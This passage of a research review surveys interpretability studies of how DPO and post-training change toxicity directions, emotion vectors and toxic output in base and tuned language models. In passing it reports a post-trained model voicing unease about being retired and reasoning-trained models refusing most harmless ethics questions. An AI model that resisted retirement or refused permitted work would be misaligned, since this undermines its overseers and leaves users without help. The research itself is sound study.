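Some of the result also follows from the set-up. The toxic examples came from pushing GPT-2 along the probe's direction, so DPO was bound to train the model away from something close to that direction. The loss also encourages small changes in the weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the base model is why the changes are so small and so widely spread. A weaker penalty, or much more preference training, might change the toxic vectors considerably.

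### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. Lee is a co-author, so the paper is partly a self-correction. They trained a probe on each model's last layer with the Jigsaw comments, and all four probes were more than 91% accurate. On a set with Jigsaw's usual balance, calling every comment harmless would be almost as accurate, but the probes also passed a second test, in which subtracting them during text generation lowered toxicity from about 0.5 to between 0.26 and 0.35.

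Yang and colleagues then asked how much of DPO's effect comes from the toxic neurons firing less. In each base model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe and set their activations to the average level they had after DPO. Everything else stayed as it was. If Lee and colleagues' first account was complete, this should have removed most of the toxicity that DPO removes. (The scores come from Detoxify, another automatic classifier, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.)

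| Change to the base model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons at their post-DPO level | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four larger groups at their post-DPO level | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, but about 3% in Llama and Gemma. When Yang and colleagues counted only neurons that visibly promote toxic words, they found three in Gemma, which accounted for 0.4% of the effect.

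The rest comes from small shifts across nearly all neurons, and many of these shifts offset each other. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less along the toxic direction, and the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups, by whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. For example, a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity but with an activation of −0.1 adds a little toxicity, and DPO reduces that by raising the activation. GPT-2 has many such neurons, but the first account covered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations.

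Setting all four groups to their post-DPO levels lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more. This is less surprising than it looks in the table, because the groups include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, more than half of the network, and exclude those whose contribution rose. The change also made the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences slightly less accurate. The negative finding about the 256 neurons holds up best. It corrects the mechanism that Lee and colleagues proposed but does not undermine their main conclusion. In all four models, the value vectors before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the training only thinly masks what pretraining left.

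Another of their experiments bears on how much of a toxicity direction is vocabulary. They took the 60% of neurons most aligned with the toxic direction and raised or lowered each one's activation by 1%, which reduced toxicity without DPO. With the probe as the toxic direction, the scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.20. When they instead used the difference in means between five single-token swear words and the single tokens "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", the scores fell to between 0.16 and 0.26.

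A direction made from five swear words therefore has most of the effect of a probe trained on more than half a million comments. Either the base models' toxicity directions largely represent coarse vocabulary, or Detoxify mainly scores coarse vocabulary, and probably both. Classifiers of this kind can also mistake dialect for abuse. None of these studies tests polite hatred or friendly swearing separately, so "swearing and insult direction" would be a safer name for what they found.

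### English training, seventeen languages

Li and colleagues tested whether training a model to avoid toxic English text also changes what it writes in other languages. A change in its Korean, for example, would suggest that toxicity is more than a list of English words to the model. They trained several multilingual models on Lee and colleagues' 24,576 English pairs, including two sizes of BLOOM, a base model pretrained on dozens of languages. They then gave each model about 1,000 provocative prompts in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations per prompt. The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation was toxic.

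Averaged over the languages, this share fell from 45.6% to 6.3% for the BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 49.2% to 14.5% for the one with 7.1 billion. Li and colleagues think the larger models improved less because they trained under 2% of those models' parameters, to save computation. Llama 3 also improved, from 64.2% to 20.1%, although its pretraining text was mostly English.

To find out why, they examined another multilingual base model, mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a probe on English comments, took the 100 value vectors closest to it and kept the 36 whose neurons fired on English toxic prompts. Many of these vectors promote words on one theme in several languages. For example, one has words for sex in English, Russian, German and Italian among the words it promotes most. Before DPO, the 36 neurons also fired on toxic prompts in many of the other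 languages. After English-only DPO, they fired less in all 17 languages.

So part of the representation of toxic text that mGPT learned in pretraining is common to many languages. This is better evidence for encoding than another accurate English probe, because the direction works on text that wasn't used to find it. Similar words across languages ("sexo", "seks") could help a little, but they can't explain the results in Korean or Arabic. The representation is not shared equally, since toxicity fell less in languages whose sentences mGPT represents less like their English translations (correlation 0.73). Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech ranked lowest.

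The themes are again broader than abuse. Of the four vectors that Li and colleagues describe in detail, two are about sex and two are about politics, with words such as "propaganda", "corrupt" and "allegations". Not all safety training transfers this well between languages. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which training models to refuse harmful requests in English had little effect in other languages.

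A few vectors can be enough to control the output even if DPO mostly works through others. Li and colleagues cut average toxicity across the languages from 0.175 to 0.032 by lowering the activations of 36 of the 196,608 neurons. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but the interventions differ. Yang and colleagues moved the toxic neurons only as far as DPO had moved them, while Li and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount of their own choosing from each activation. That can make an activation clearly negative, and a neuron with a negative activation subtracts its value vector from the stream. The intervention therefore amounts to steering away from toxicity with the sum of 36 vectors.

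### Newer base models

Few studies have replicated these findings on newer base models, and most of those focus more on removing toxicity than on what preference training does to it. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the work of Lee and colleagues. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small Chinese base model from 2025, a Jigsaw probe again exceeded 94% accuracy, and the value vectors closest to it again promoted swear words. Multiplying the activations of the corresponding neurons by ten made the model's text much more toxic.

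Silencing the 500 most toxic value vectors reduced toxicity by only 0.04 in Qwen3 and 0.08 in GPT-2 medium. Duan and colleagues argue that the remaining vectors can add up to the same direction. In Qwen3, for example, some value vectors that point away from toxicity promote obscenities when their neuron has a negative activation. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' findings on DPO, and it means that a list of toxic neurons is a poor description of where toxicity is encoded in a model.

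Their alternative is a subspace, a small set of directions that all the layers share. An earlier version of the work, *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), extracted such directions from four base models and removed them from the value vectors. It removed 4 directions out of 1,024 in GPT-2 medium and 45 out of 4,096 in Mistral-7B. Toxicity fell from 0.480 to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.425 to 0.271 in Mistral, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. This control makes the result some of the better evidence that the directions affect output. But 62% to 76% of the toxicity score remained in the three larger models, so the subspace is evidently not the only source of toxicity. In two of the models, one of the top directions was also largely about sex and gender, with "male" and "female" among its words.

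The evidence that all layers share these directions is weaker. Duan and colleagues added a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied by 100, to the average activation of an early or late layer, and the words read off the result became obscene. Adding a large enough multiple of a vector that promotes swear words would produce this result in any layer, whether or not the layer uses the direction. *Projecting Out the Malice* also reports that the directions extracted from neighbouring middle layers of Qwen3 are nearly identical, which is more informative, but that those from the first and last layers promote no toxic words. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) also describes toxicity as spread over layers, after a method developed to remove hazardous knowledge worked poorly on toxicity.

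Among the newer studies, only *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) measures how well probes work after ordinary DPO. It had the base version of Gemma-3-1B reply to toxic comments. DPO on preferences chosen by an automatic classifier lowered the share of toxic replies from 23% to 11%. Probes trained before DPO then had an AUC of 0.866, and probes retrained on the new model had 0.770. Probes could still detect toxicity, but less accurately than expected if DPO had only bypassed the model's toxicity representations.

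The order of those two figures is odd, because a probe fitted to the new model should do at least as well as an old one. If the new probes were trained on 500 replies, as the old ones were, they had only about 55 toxic examples to learn from, which may be the reason. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and call their results noisy. When they instead let a probe choose the preferred replies, toxicity fell slightly less, to 14% or 15%, and fresh probes had an AUC of 0.926 or higher. How well a toxicity direction survives may therefore depend on how the preference pairs were made, and Lee and colleagues used a probe to make theirs.

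Wehner and Fritz also trained ten probes on the same unmodified model, each with a different 500 replies, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.25 between them. A similarity of 0.25 between one probe from before DPO and one from after it therefore would not show that the training had replaced the direction. Such comparisons need a baseline from repeated probes, or much more training data per probe.

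Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) build on the bypass finding in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They call the changes made by DPO superficial because probes can still find the harmful directions afterwards, and they propose a training method that targets the activations. The mix of pretraining text may also matter, since *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that DPO works better when that mix includes some toxic text from the forum 4chan.

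The direct comparisons before and after DPO cover models of at most 8 billion parameters, and in each case the only training between the two measurements was DPO on toxicity. Companies train assistants on many more examples and subjects, often with reinforcement learning as well. That training could bypass the toxic vectors in the same way or rewrite them, but nobody has published the same measurements on a large base model and the assistant made from it.

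## The same emotion directions before and after post-training

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with those in the large base model it was made from. The team extracted vectors for 171 emotions with the procedure that Hollowell later repeated on Gemma 2.

They then gave both models prompts in a chat format, in which the word "Assistant" and a colon follow the user's message. At the colon, the model has read the message but written nothing yet, so the activation there should reflect the tone of the coming reply. The cosine similarities between this activation and the 171 vectors form an emotional profile of the model. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally charged, such as a message from a user who has stopped talking to most people because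 the chatbot understands them better.

Across the 171 emotions, the two models' profiles correlated at *r* = 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the charged ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the base model's profile accounts for about 69% of the variation in Claude's on neutral prompts, but only 45% on charged ones.

After post-training, Claude's readings for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad were higher, and those for playful, exuberant, spiteful, enthusiastic and obstinate were lower. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training pushed the assistant away from both flattery and hostility, towards a more measured tone.

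The replies changed too. When a user called the model the most intelligent AI they had ever met, the base model said it was "flattered", while Claude replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". When asked about being retired, the base model accepted the idea calmly, while Claude described "something unsettling about obsolescence". These prompts were among those with the largest changes, so they probably exaggerate the usual difference. A higher "gloomy" reading doesn't have to mean gloomy text, since with the isolated user it accompanied a frank warning about the user's isolation.

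The changes themselves were similar on both kinds of prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. A simple mechanism would produce this. Suppose post-training adds the same vector δ to the activation *h* at the colon, whatever the prompt. The projection onto an emotion's unit vector *u* then changes from *h* · *u* to

(*h* + δ) · *u* = *h* · *u* + δ · *u*

The change, δ · *u*, doesn't depend on the prompt, so the changes on neutral and charged prompts would correlate perfectly. (Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the activation, which complicates this slightly.) Lee and colleagues found an offset of this kind in GPT-2 after DPO. If Claude has one too, training meant to stop it from flattering people could also make it sound more sombre about unrelated things. But the changes were somewhat larger on the charged prompts, so a constant offset can't be the whole explanation.

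Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the two models' preferences. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. For Claude, being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping defraud elderly people scored 583. The base model's preferences were highly correlated with Claude's, except on misaligned and unsafe activities, which consistently scored lower for Claude.

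In Claude, these preferences depend partly on the emotion vectors. Adding the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered the activity's score by 303 points on average. This is some evidence that the post-trained model uses the kind of directions that pretraining produces, although the vector did not come from the base model.

### Directions that move, and base models that have read assistant text

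Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for Claude before and after post-training, assuming that each direction kept its meaning. They did not measure whether the directions had moved, which limits what the comparison can show. If the direction for "playful" had rotated by 30 degrees, its reading would fall to 87% (cos 30°) of the old one even if the model represented playfulness as strongly as before. This would look like a drop in playfulness. But such drift should mostly lower readings, so it is a poor explanation for a rise in brooding, gloomy and sad together.

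Hollowell repeated the measurement on three sizes of Gemma 2, applying the tuned model's vectors to both the base and tuned models while they read 500 neutral dialogues. The two models' emotion profiles correlated at more than 0.99 at every size. Much of this agreement came from the average activation, which is similar in the two models and gives each emotion roughly the same reading in both. After Hollowell subtracted each model's own average, the correlation was 0.83 for the model with 2 billion parameters, −0.12 for the one with 9 billion and 0.95 for the one with 27 billion.

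The negative correlation may come from a few coordinates, which can dominate the result because the subtraction removes about 98% of the length of the vector behind the profile. Leaving out 21 of the 3,584 coordinates raised the correlation for the 9-billion-parameter model to 0.96. Still, Claude's 0.83 and 0.67 also come from plain cosine similarities, and a shared average may have raised them. It would not have affected the differences between the two models, because it cancels when one profile is subtracted from the other.

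The more serious problem is that the "pretrained" Claude answers like an assistant. When asked about being retired, it wrote, "I'm an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest." The user's question had mentioned Anthropic but not "helpful, harmless, and honest", a well-known formula of the company's. The base model must have learned this phrase from text by or about AI assistants. It is unclear whether Anthropic included such text on purpose or it came in with the web pages.

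The base model's readings at the colon therefore show how it predicts a chatbot would reply, not how ordinary human writing would continue. Many earlier chatbots were cheerful and quick to flatter, so part of the change from "enthusiastic" to "reflective" may come from the difference between Claude and those chatbots. The comparison probably also understates how much post-training would change a base model that had never been trained on chatbot replies, since such a model might treat "Assistant:" as introducing a shop assistant in a play.

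Any base model trained on web text from 2023 or later may have this problem, and that probably includes Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. GPT-2 and Pythia were trained on text older than ChatGPT, so the sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in them can't have come from assistant transcripts. No similar evidence exists for more specific emotions. Researchers could check for assistant text directly in a model with public training data. Apertus-8B is one such model, but van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted emotion vectors only from its tuned version.

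### What exists before tuning

Studies of open models consistently find that emotion directions exist before post-training, at least in base models as companies now make them. Keeman's *Whether, Not Which* (2026) has the test that best rules out the possibility that these directions only track emotion words. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes that each evoke one of eight emotions without naming any feeling. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with an untouched plate, a man's photo and a small urn.

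Keeman trained probes on the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In all six models, the probes separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. The probes might have been detecting vividness rather than emotion, so Keeman also tested 24 vivid scenes without emotional content. The probe gave these an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional.

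Telling the eight emotions apart was harder. The AUC was 0.954, 0.988 and 0.989 in the three base models and 0.933, 0.981 and 0.987 in their tuned versions. Each base model scored slightly higher than its tuned version, but the differences are small given how few texts there were. Nobody else checked whether the scenes evoke the intended emotions, but this weakness affects base and tuned models equally.

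Hollowell cites a similar result for physical and emotional pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted a pain direction from 25 models, and it separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and tuned models.

These results concern encoding, while Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) come closer to showing reuse in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to walk through a text maze made of emoji with no good or bad associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty and a third almost nothing. They then computed a vector for punished paths by taking the average activation on those paths and subtracting the average on the others, and did the same for rewarded paths. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

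Outside the maze, adding the punishment vector made the models describe themselves in negative terms, refuse requests, express uncertainty and keep going back on their own reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. On maths questions, activations leaned towards the reward vector when the model's answer was right and towards the punishment vector when it was wrong. The vectors also worked in models that had not been trained on the maze, including Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no post-training. Han and colleagues conclude that this axis already existed and that reinforcement learning linked the maze to it.

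There is good evidence that the axis works in base models, but there are two reasons not to equate it with the valence axis from the emotion stories. First, Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, notes that the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.12. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the overlap is more than chance, but the axes are still nearly perpendicular. Second, Williams argues that such an axis could represent preferences or value judgements instead of pleasantness, and this one may mostly track success and failure.

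The other reason is that the vectors came from models that had already learned the maze. When Han and colleagues computed them in models not trained on the maze, the rewarded and punished paths did not fall on opposite sides of the emotional valence axis. A vector from a lightly trained model should work in the original, because most of the weights are nearly the same. The experiment shows that the base model's later layers respond when the direction is added, but not how much the model uses the direction otherwise.

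The result may help explain the swearing that Vals AI found in long, failing runs. If a base model has a direction for things going badly, reinforcement learning on hard tasks could link failure to it more strongly, which could lead to frustrated language. There is evidence for parts of this explanation in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues searched transcripts from Claude's reinforcement learning and found the "frustrated" vector active when a program's interface did not respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector active when data seemed contradictory. Claude's "angry" vector promotes the f-word, its "calm" vector suppresses it, and steering Claude away from "calm" made it swear in a reply. But Han and colleagues did not measure swearing, and nobody has shown every step from failure to swearing in one model.

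### Whether tuning rearranges the directions

The open-model studies disagree about whether tuning changes how the emotions are arranged. Hollowell ran the more careful test. Before extracting the vectors, he registered his predictions and, for most measures, the smallest change he would count as an effect. He compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. He expected tuning to raise the correlations of the first two components with human ratings of valence and arousal, and would count only a rise of at least 0.15.

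| Gemma 2 | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9 billion | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Averaged over the three model sizes, tuning raised valence by 0.06 and lowered arousal by 0.08. Both changes were well under the threshold. The similarities between all pairs of emotions also barely changed, with an agreement above 0.99.

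Tuning still appears to make Gemma's valence axis slightly cleaner and its arousal axis slightly weaker. Hollowell's threshold treats the two correlations in each comparison as independent, although both use ratings of the same 45 emotions. He calculates that this makes the threshold at least six times too strict. A later analysis that allows for the overlap puts the rise in the valence correlation between 0.03 and 0.09 and the fall in the arousal correlation between 0.04 and 0.13. Hollowell had not registered this analysis, but the changes go the same way at all three model sizes.

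The directions for "regretful", "guilty" and "remorseful" were among those that moved most at every model size. In the largest model, "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved furthest. Hollowell tested whether tuning specifically displaces moral emotions such as guilt and found no clear effect, but the test included only seven such emotions.

Keeman, by contrast, found that tuning reorganised the emotions in some models. He used the silhouette score, which measures how tightly a group of points clusters. For each text, let *a* be its average distance to the other texts in its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is

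(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

The score is close to 1 when groups are tight and separate, and close to 0 when they overlap. Keeman grouped the texts once by emotion and once by type. The two types were his own scenes and crowdsourced sentences that name the emotion.

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Score by emotion | Score by type of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 12 of 16 | 0.042 | 0.108 |
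| Llama-3.2-1B, tuned | 11 of 16 | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 18 of 32 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 32 of 32 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 33 of 42 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 22 of 42 | 0.038 | 0.133 |

Tuning doubled the emotion score in the larger Llama model, more than halved it in Gemma, and left it almost unchanged in the small Llama. All the scores are low, so even the best clusters overlap heavily. Keeman calls this part of the work exploratory. He ran 48 tests of whether scenes with the same emotion but different topics lie closer together. None was significant after correction for multiple testing, and he estimates that the tests had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size he saw.

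Hollowell and Keeman both studied Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version. Hollowell found the arrangement of the emotions nearly unchanged after tuning, while Keeman found much weaker clustering. Since they studied the same models, the disagreement must come from the methods or from chance.

The two findings could both be correct. One likely cause of the difference is that Hollowell compared averages over 1,200 stories per emotion, whereas Keeman compared individual texts, with about 22 per emotion. Suppose two grief texts lie at 9 and 11 along some direction before tuning, and two anger texts lie at 19 and 21. After tuning, the grief texts lie at 4 and 16 and the anger texts at 14 and 26. The averages are still 10 and 20, so Hollowell's method would find no change, but the two groups now overlap and their silhouette scores would fall.

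The choice of layer may matter even more. Keeman took his clustering scores at the layer where each model's probe did best, but the probes are near-perfect in many layers, so tiny differences decide which layer that is. The table lists the best layers for the sentences that name an emotion. If the clustering scores come from these layers, the larger Llama's base version was measured just past the middle and its tuned version at the very end, while Gemma's base version was measured much deeper than its tuned one. In both pairs, the version measured at the deeper layer had the sharper emotion clusters. In the small Llama, where the two versions were measured at neighboring layers, the scores were almost equal. The difference Keeman found between the two families may therefore come mostly from the choice of layer.

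Results can also differ a lot between nearby layers. In Hollowell's base model with 2 billion parameters, the correlation with arousal is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, a larger difference than tuning made at any model size. Van der Ben and colleagues found that in the tuned model Gemma-4-E4B, with one of two sets of stories, the first component's correlation with valence dropped from its peak at layer 16 to almost zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changed between those layers.

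The studies also measured the models at different points. Hollowell gave Gemma plain text and averaged over most of each story, so his vectors describe a model that is reading. Keeman asked for a classification and took the activation just before the answer, and Sofroniew and colleagues took it just before the reply. Post-training mainly teaches a model how to answer, so its effects should be largest just before it answers. This would fit the gap between Gemma's near-perfect agreement before subtraction and Claude's 0.67 on charged prompts, although the models, companies and prompts differ too. Measuring Gemma 2 9B and its tuned version in both ways at every layer would separate these explanations. This would be easy to do, since Hollowell has released his vectors and Keeman his scenes.

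So far there is no sign that post-training generally shifts models toward gloomy emotions, as it did Claude. Hollowell correlated the changes in Gemma's readings with those in Claude's across the 171 emotions and got −0.24, 0.23 and 0.03 for the three model sizes. "Spiteful" fell more than any other emotion in Claude, but it had the fourth-largest rise in the smallest Gemma. In the largest Gemma, post-training raised "resigned", "indifferent" and several anxious emotions, and lowered "nostalgic", "guilty" and "reflective". "Reflective" had one of the largest rises in Claude. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because Hollowell used only neutral dialogues. But the three Gemma models were given the same prompts, and the changes in the largest still correlated at only about 0.2 with those in the two smaller ones. The effect of post-training on the readings therefore varies even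 within one model family, although the emotion directions themselves are much alike across these models.

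## What base and fine-tuned models write when sampled

Researchers measure what models tend to write by sampling their output. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the best-known test of this kind, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, a quarter from each of four levels of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. A model reads the first half, about 12 tokens on average, and writes up to 20 more.

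Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt from five base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. They scored each continuation with Perspective API and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. Depending on the model, 82% to 90% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation, as did 44% to 60% of harmless prompts.

These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are easy to misread. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk *p* per continuation, GPT-2's figure of 48% would mean

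1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.48

which gives *p* ≈ 2.6%. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average is higher, by an unknown amount. The calculation is safer for text that GPT-2 wrote with no prompt except its start-of-text marker, because every sample then has the same starting point. A set of 25 such samples contained a toxic one 33% of the time, or about 1.6% per sample.

Perspective API rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic, although OpenAI had excluded links from some offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 of the documents had appeared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which it banned. The 4.3% isn't directly comparable with the 1.6% for GPT-2's 20-token samples, because documents are much longer, but nothing here suggests that GPT-2's output was more toxic than its training text.

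Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents. Training on non-toxic documents lowered the chance of at least one toxic text among 25 unprompted samples from 33% to 9%, while training on toxic documents raised it to 93%. After the non-toxic training, 23% of harmless prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation.

The scorer, Perspective API, is a weak point. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand, they agreed with it on 80. It overrates the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or contains swear words. Google has also retrained it without notice, so scores from different years may not match. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can repeat the original test exactly.

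### Why a base model has no default tone

Some harmless prompts made all five models write something toxic. Many of these prompts contained an opening quotation mark or ended in a phrase like "full of", which on the web often comes before an insult. A base model continues whatever document the prompt suggests, so its tone depends on the likely writer of that document.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of possible writers. In simplified form, with *z* standing for a writer in a particular state of mind:

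P(text | context) = sum over all *z* of P(text | context, *z*) × P(*z* | context)

Suppose the writer of a harmless opening has a 2% chance of being abusive, and that abusive writers insult someone in 60% of continuations and other writers in 1%. The model should then write an insult in 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.2% of its continuations. If the opening already contains an insult, the chance that the writer is abusive might be 70%, and the rate rises to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 42.3%. Both rates come from the same model, so neither is its "real" rate of insults.

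Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions on text that included Reddit threads and chatbot conversations. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a measure of how closely a set of generated texts matches a set of human ones, where 1 means indistinguishable. The tuned versions scored lower, and their continuations varied less. This supports the mixture view in general but is weak evidence about tone, because the measure relies on text embeddings, which Kang and colleagues say tend to miss a writer's emotional state.

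In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,096 texts from each of their base models, either with no prompt or with the prompt "en.wikipedia.org". The address lowered the average toxicity score. The effect was larger in a model trained on documents with web addresses at the top, but it also appeared in an ordinary base model.

A label has less influence when the model also has text to continue. Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL, a model that takes a label for the kind of text it should write. Its unprompted text was clearly less toxic with the Wikipedia label than with the label for web pages. The difference nearly disappeared when CTRL had half a sentence from the web to continue. With the Wikipedia label, 44% of harmless prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 50% with the web label.

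Unprompted samples come closest to showing a base model's default writing, but they range over every kind of document in the training text. Post-training narrows this range. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models open-ended requests and found that the topic was largely fixed before the first token in tuned models, but not in base models.

Even a tuned model's usual style depends on the chat format. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) prompted 16 open models, most of them tuned, with short openings such as "Actually," and no chat format. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, and Llama models most often wrote literary text. With the chat format, models tended to write questions about what the user wanted. A fair comparison of a base model with its tuned version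 therefore needs the same context for both, and its result holds only for similar contexts.

### Toxicity before and after tuning

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) gave base and instruction-tuned models the same 2,400 prompts. Of these, 2,000 came from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them chosen for severe toxicity, and the other 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated one continuation per prompt, up to 50 tokens long, using the most likely token at each step. A hate-speech classifier then scored each continuation.

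Hawkins and colleagues then trained the tuned models further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. The table gives the share of toxic continuations.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Tuned further on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
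| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The companies' own tuning lowered toxicity in all four models. The harmless training then raised it in three of them, and also in two Phi models from Microsoft, whose base versions are not public. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B returned almost to their base rates. We would expect this if tuning mostly bypasses what the models learned in pretraining, as Lee and colleagues found for DPO in GPT-2.

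The bypass explanation fits Gemma-2B less well, because after the Dolly training it was more toxic than its own base version. Similar rates also don't prove that the same text or the same directions have come back. Another possible explanation is that tuned models score low because they refuse to continue offensive prompts, and Dolly training weakens the refusals. Refusals are probably not the main reason for Gemma-2-2B's low rate, though, because a version altered to refuse less produced toxic text only 0.8% of the time. An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B produced it 10% of the time.

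Later comparisons also find that instruction tuning lowers toxicity. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave toxic and harmless prompts to the base and tuned versions of two models:

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
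| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.7% | 79.3% |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in RealToxicityPrompts. Zhang and colleagues call them average toxicity scores, but an average can't exceed the expected highest score, which is only 0.84 for base Llama on toxic prompts. If so, tuning removed most of the toxicity after harmless openings but much less after toxic ones. The tuned models still largely matched the tone of the prompt.

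Training for reasoning can undo part of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further to write out their reasoning. On about 1,200 toxic prompts, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models, 20.3% for models trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers, 31.4% for those trained with reinforcement learning, and 41.9% for those fine-tuned on written-out reasoning.

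The highest figure may partly reflect general damage to the models, since those fine-tuned on written-out reasoning also refused 83% of harmless ethics questions and answered almost no factual questions correctly. The reinforcement-learning result is more convincing because those models kept most of their accuracy on the same tests. A model trained on code showed a similar rise, so mathematical training data can't be the only cause. Kini and colleagues scored only final answers, whereas Vals AI found swearing in the reasoning, but in both cases training on tasks seems to have made the models' language less restrained. The comparison included no base models, so it is unclear whether the reasoning models became more like their base versions or changed in some other way.

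### Distress in Gemma

In all these comparisons, the companies' original instruction tuning made models less toxic. *Gemma Needs Help*, by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), is the main counterexample, although it concerns expressions of distress rather than insults. In the typical test, the user posed a number puzzle with no solution and told the model that each answer was wrong, for up to eight rounds. Other tests used factual questions, requests for opinions and ordinary prompts from chat logs. Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 replies from each of nine models.

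Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10. A mild apology scores 1 or 2, "I give up" about 3 or 4, and a complete breakdown 9 or 10. Soligo and colleagues count scores of 5 and above as high frustration. A second model rated 260 of the replies, and its ratings were within one point of Claude Sonnet 4's for 78% of them.

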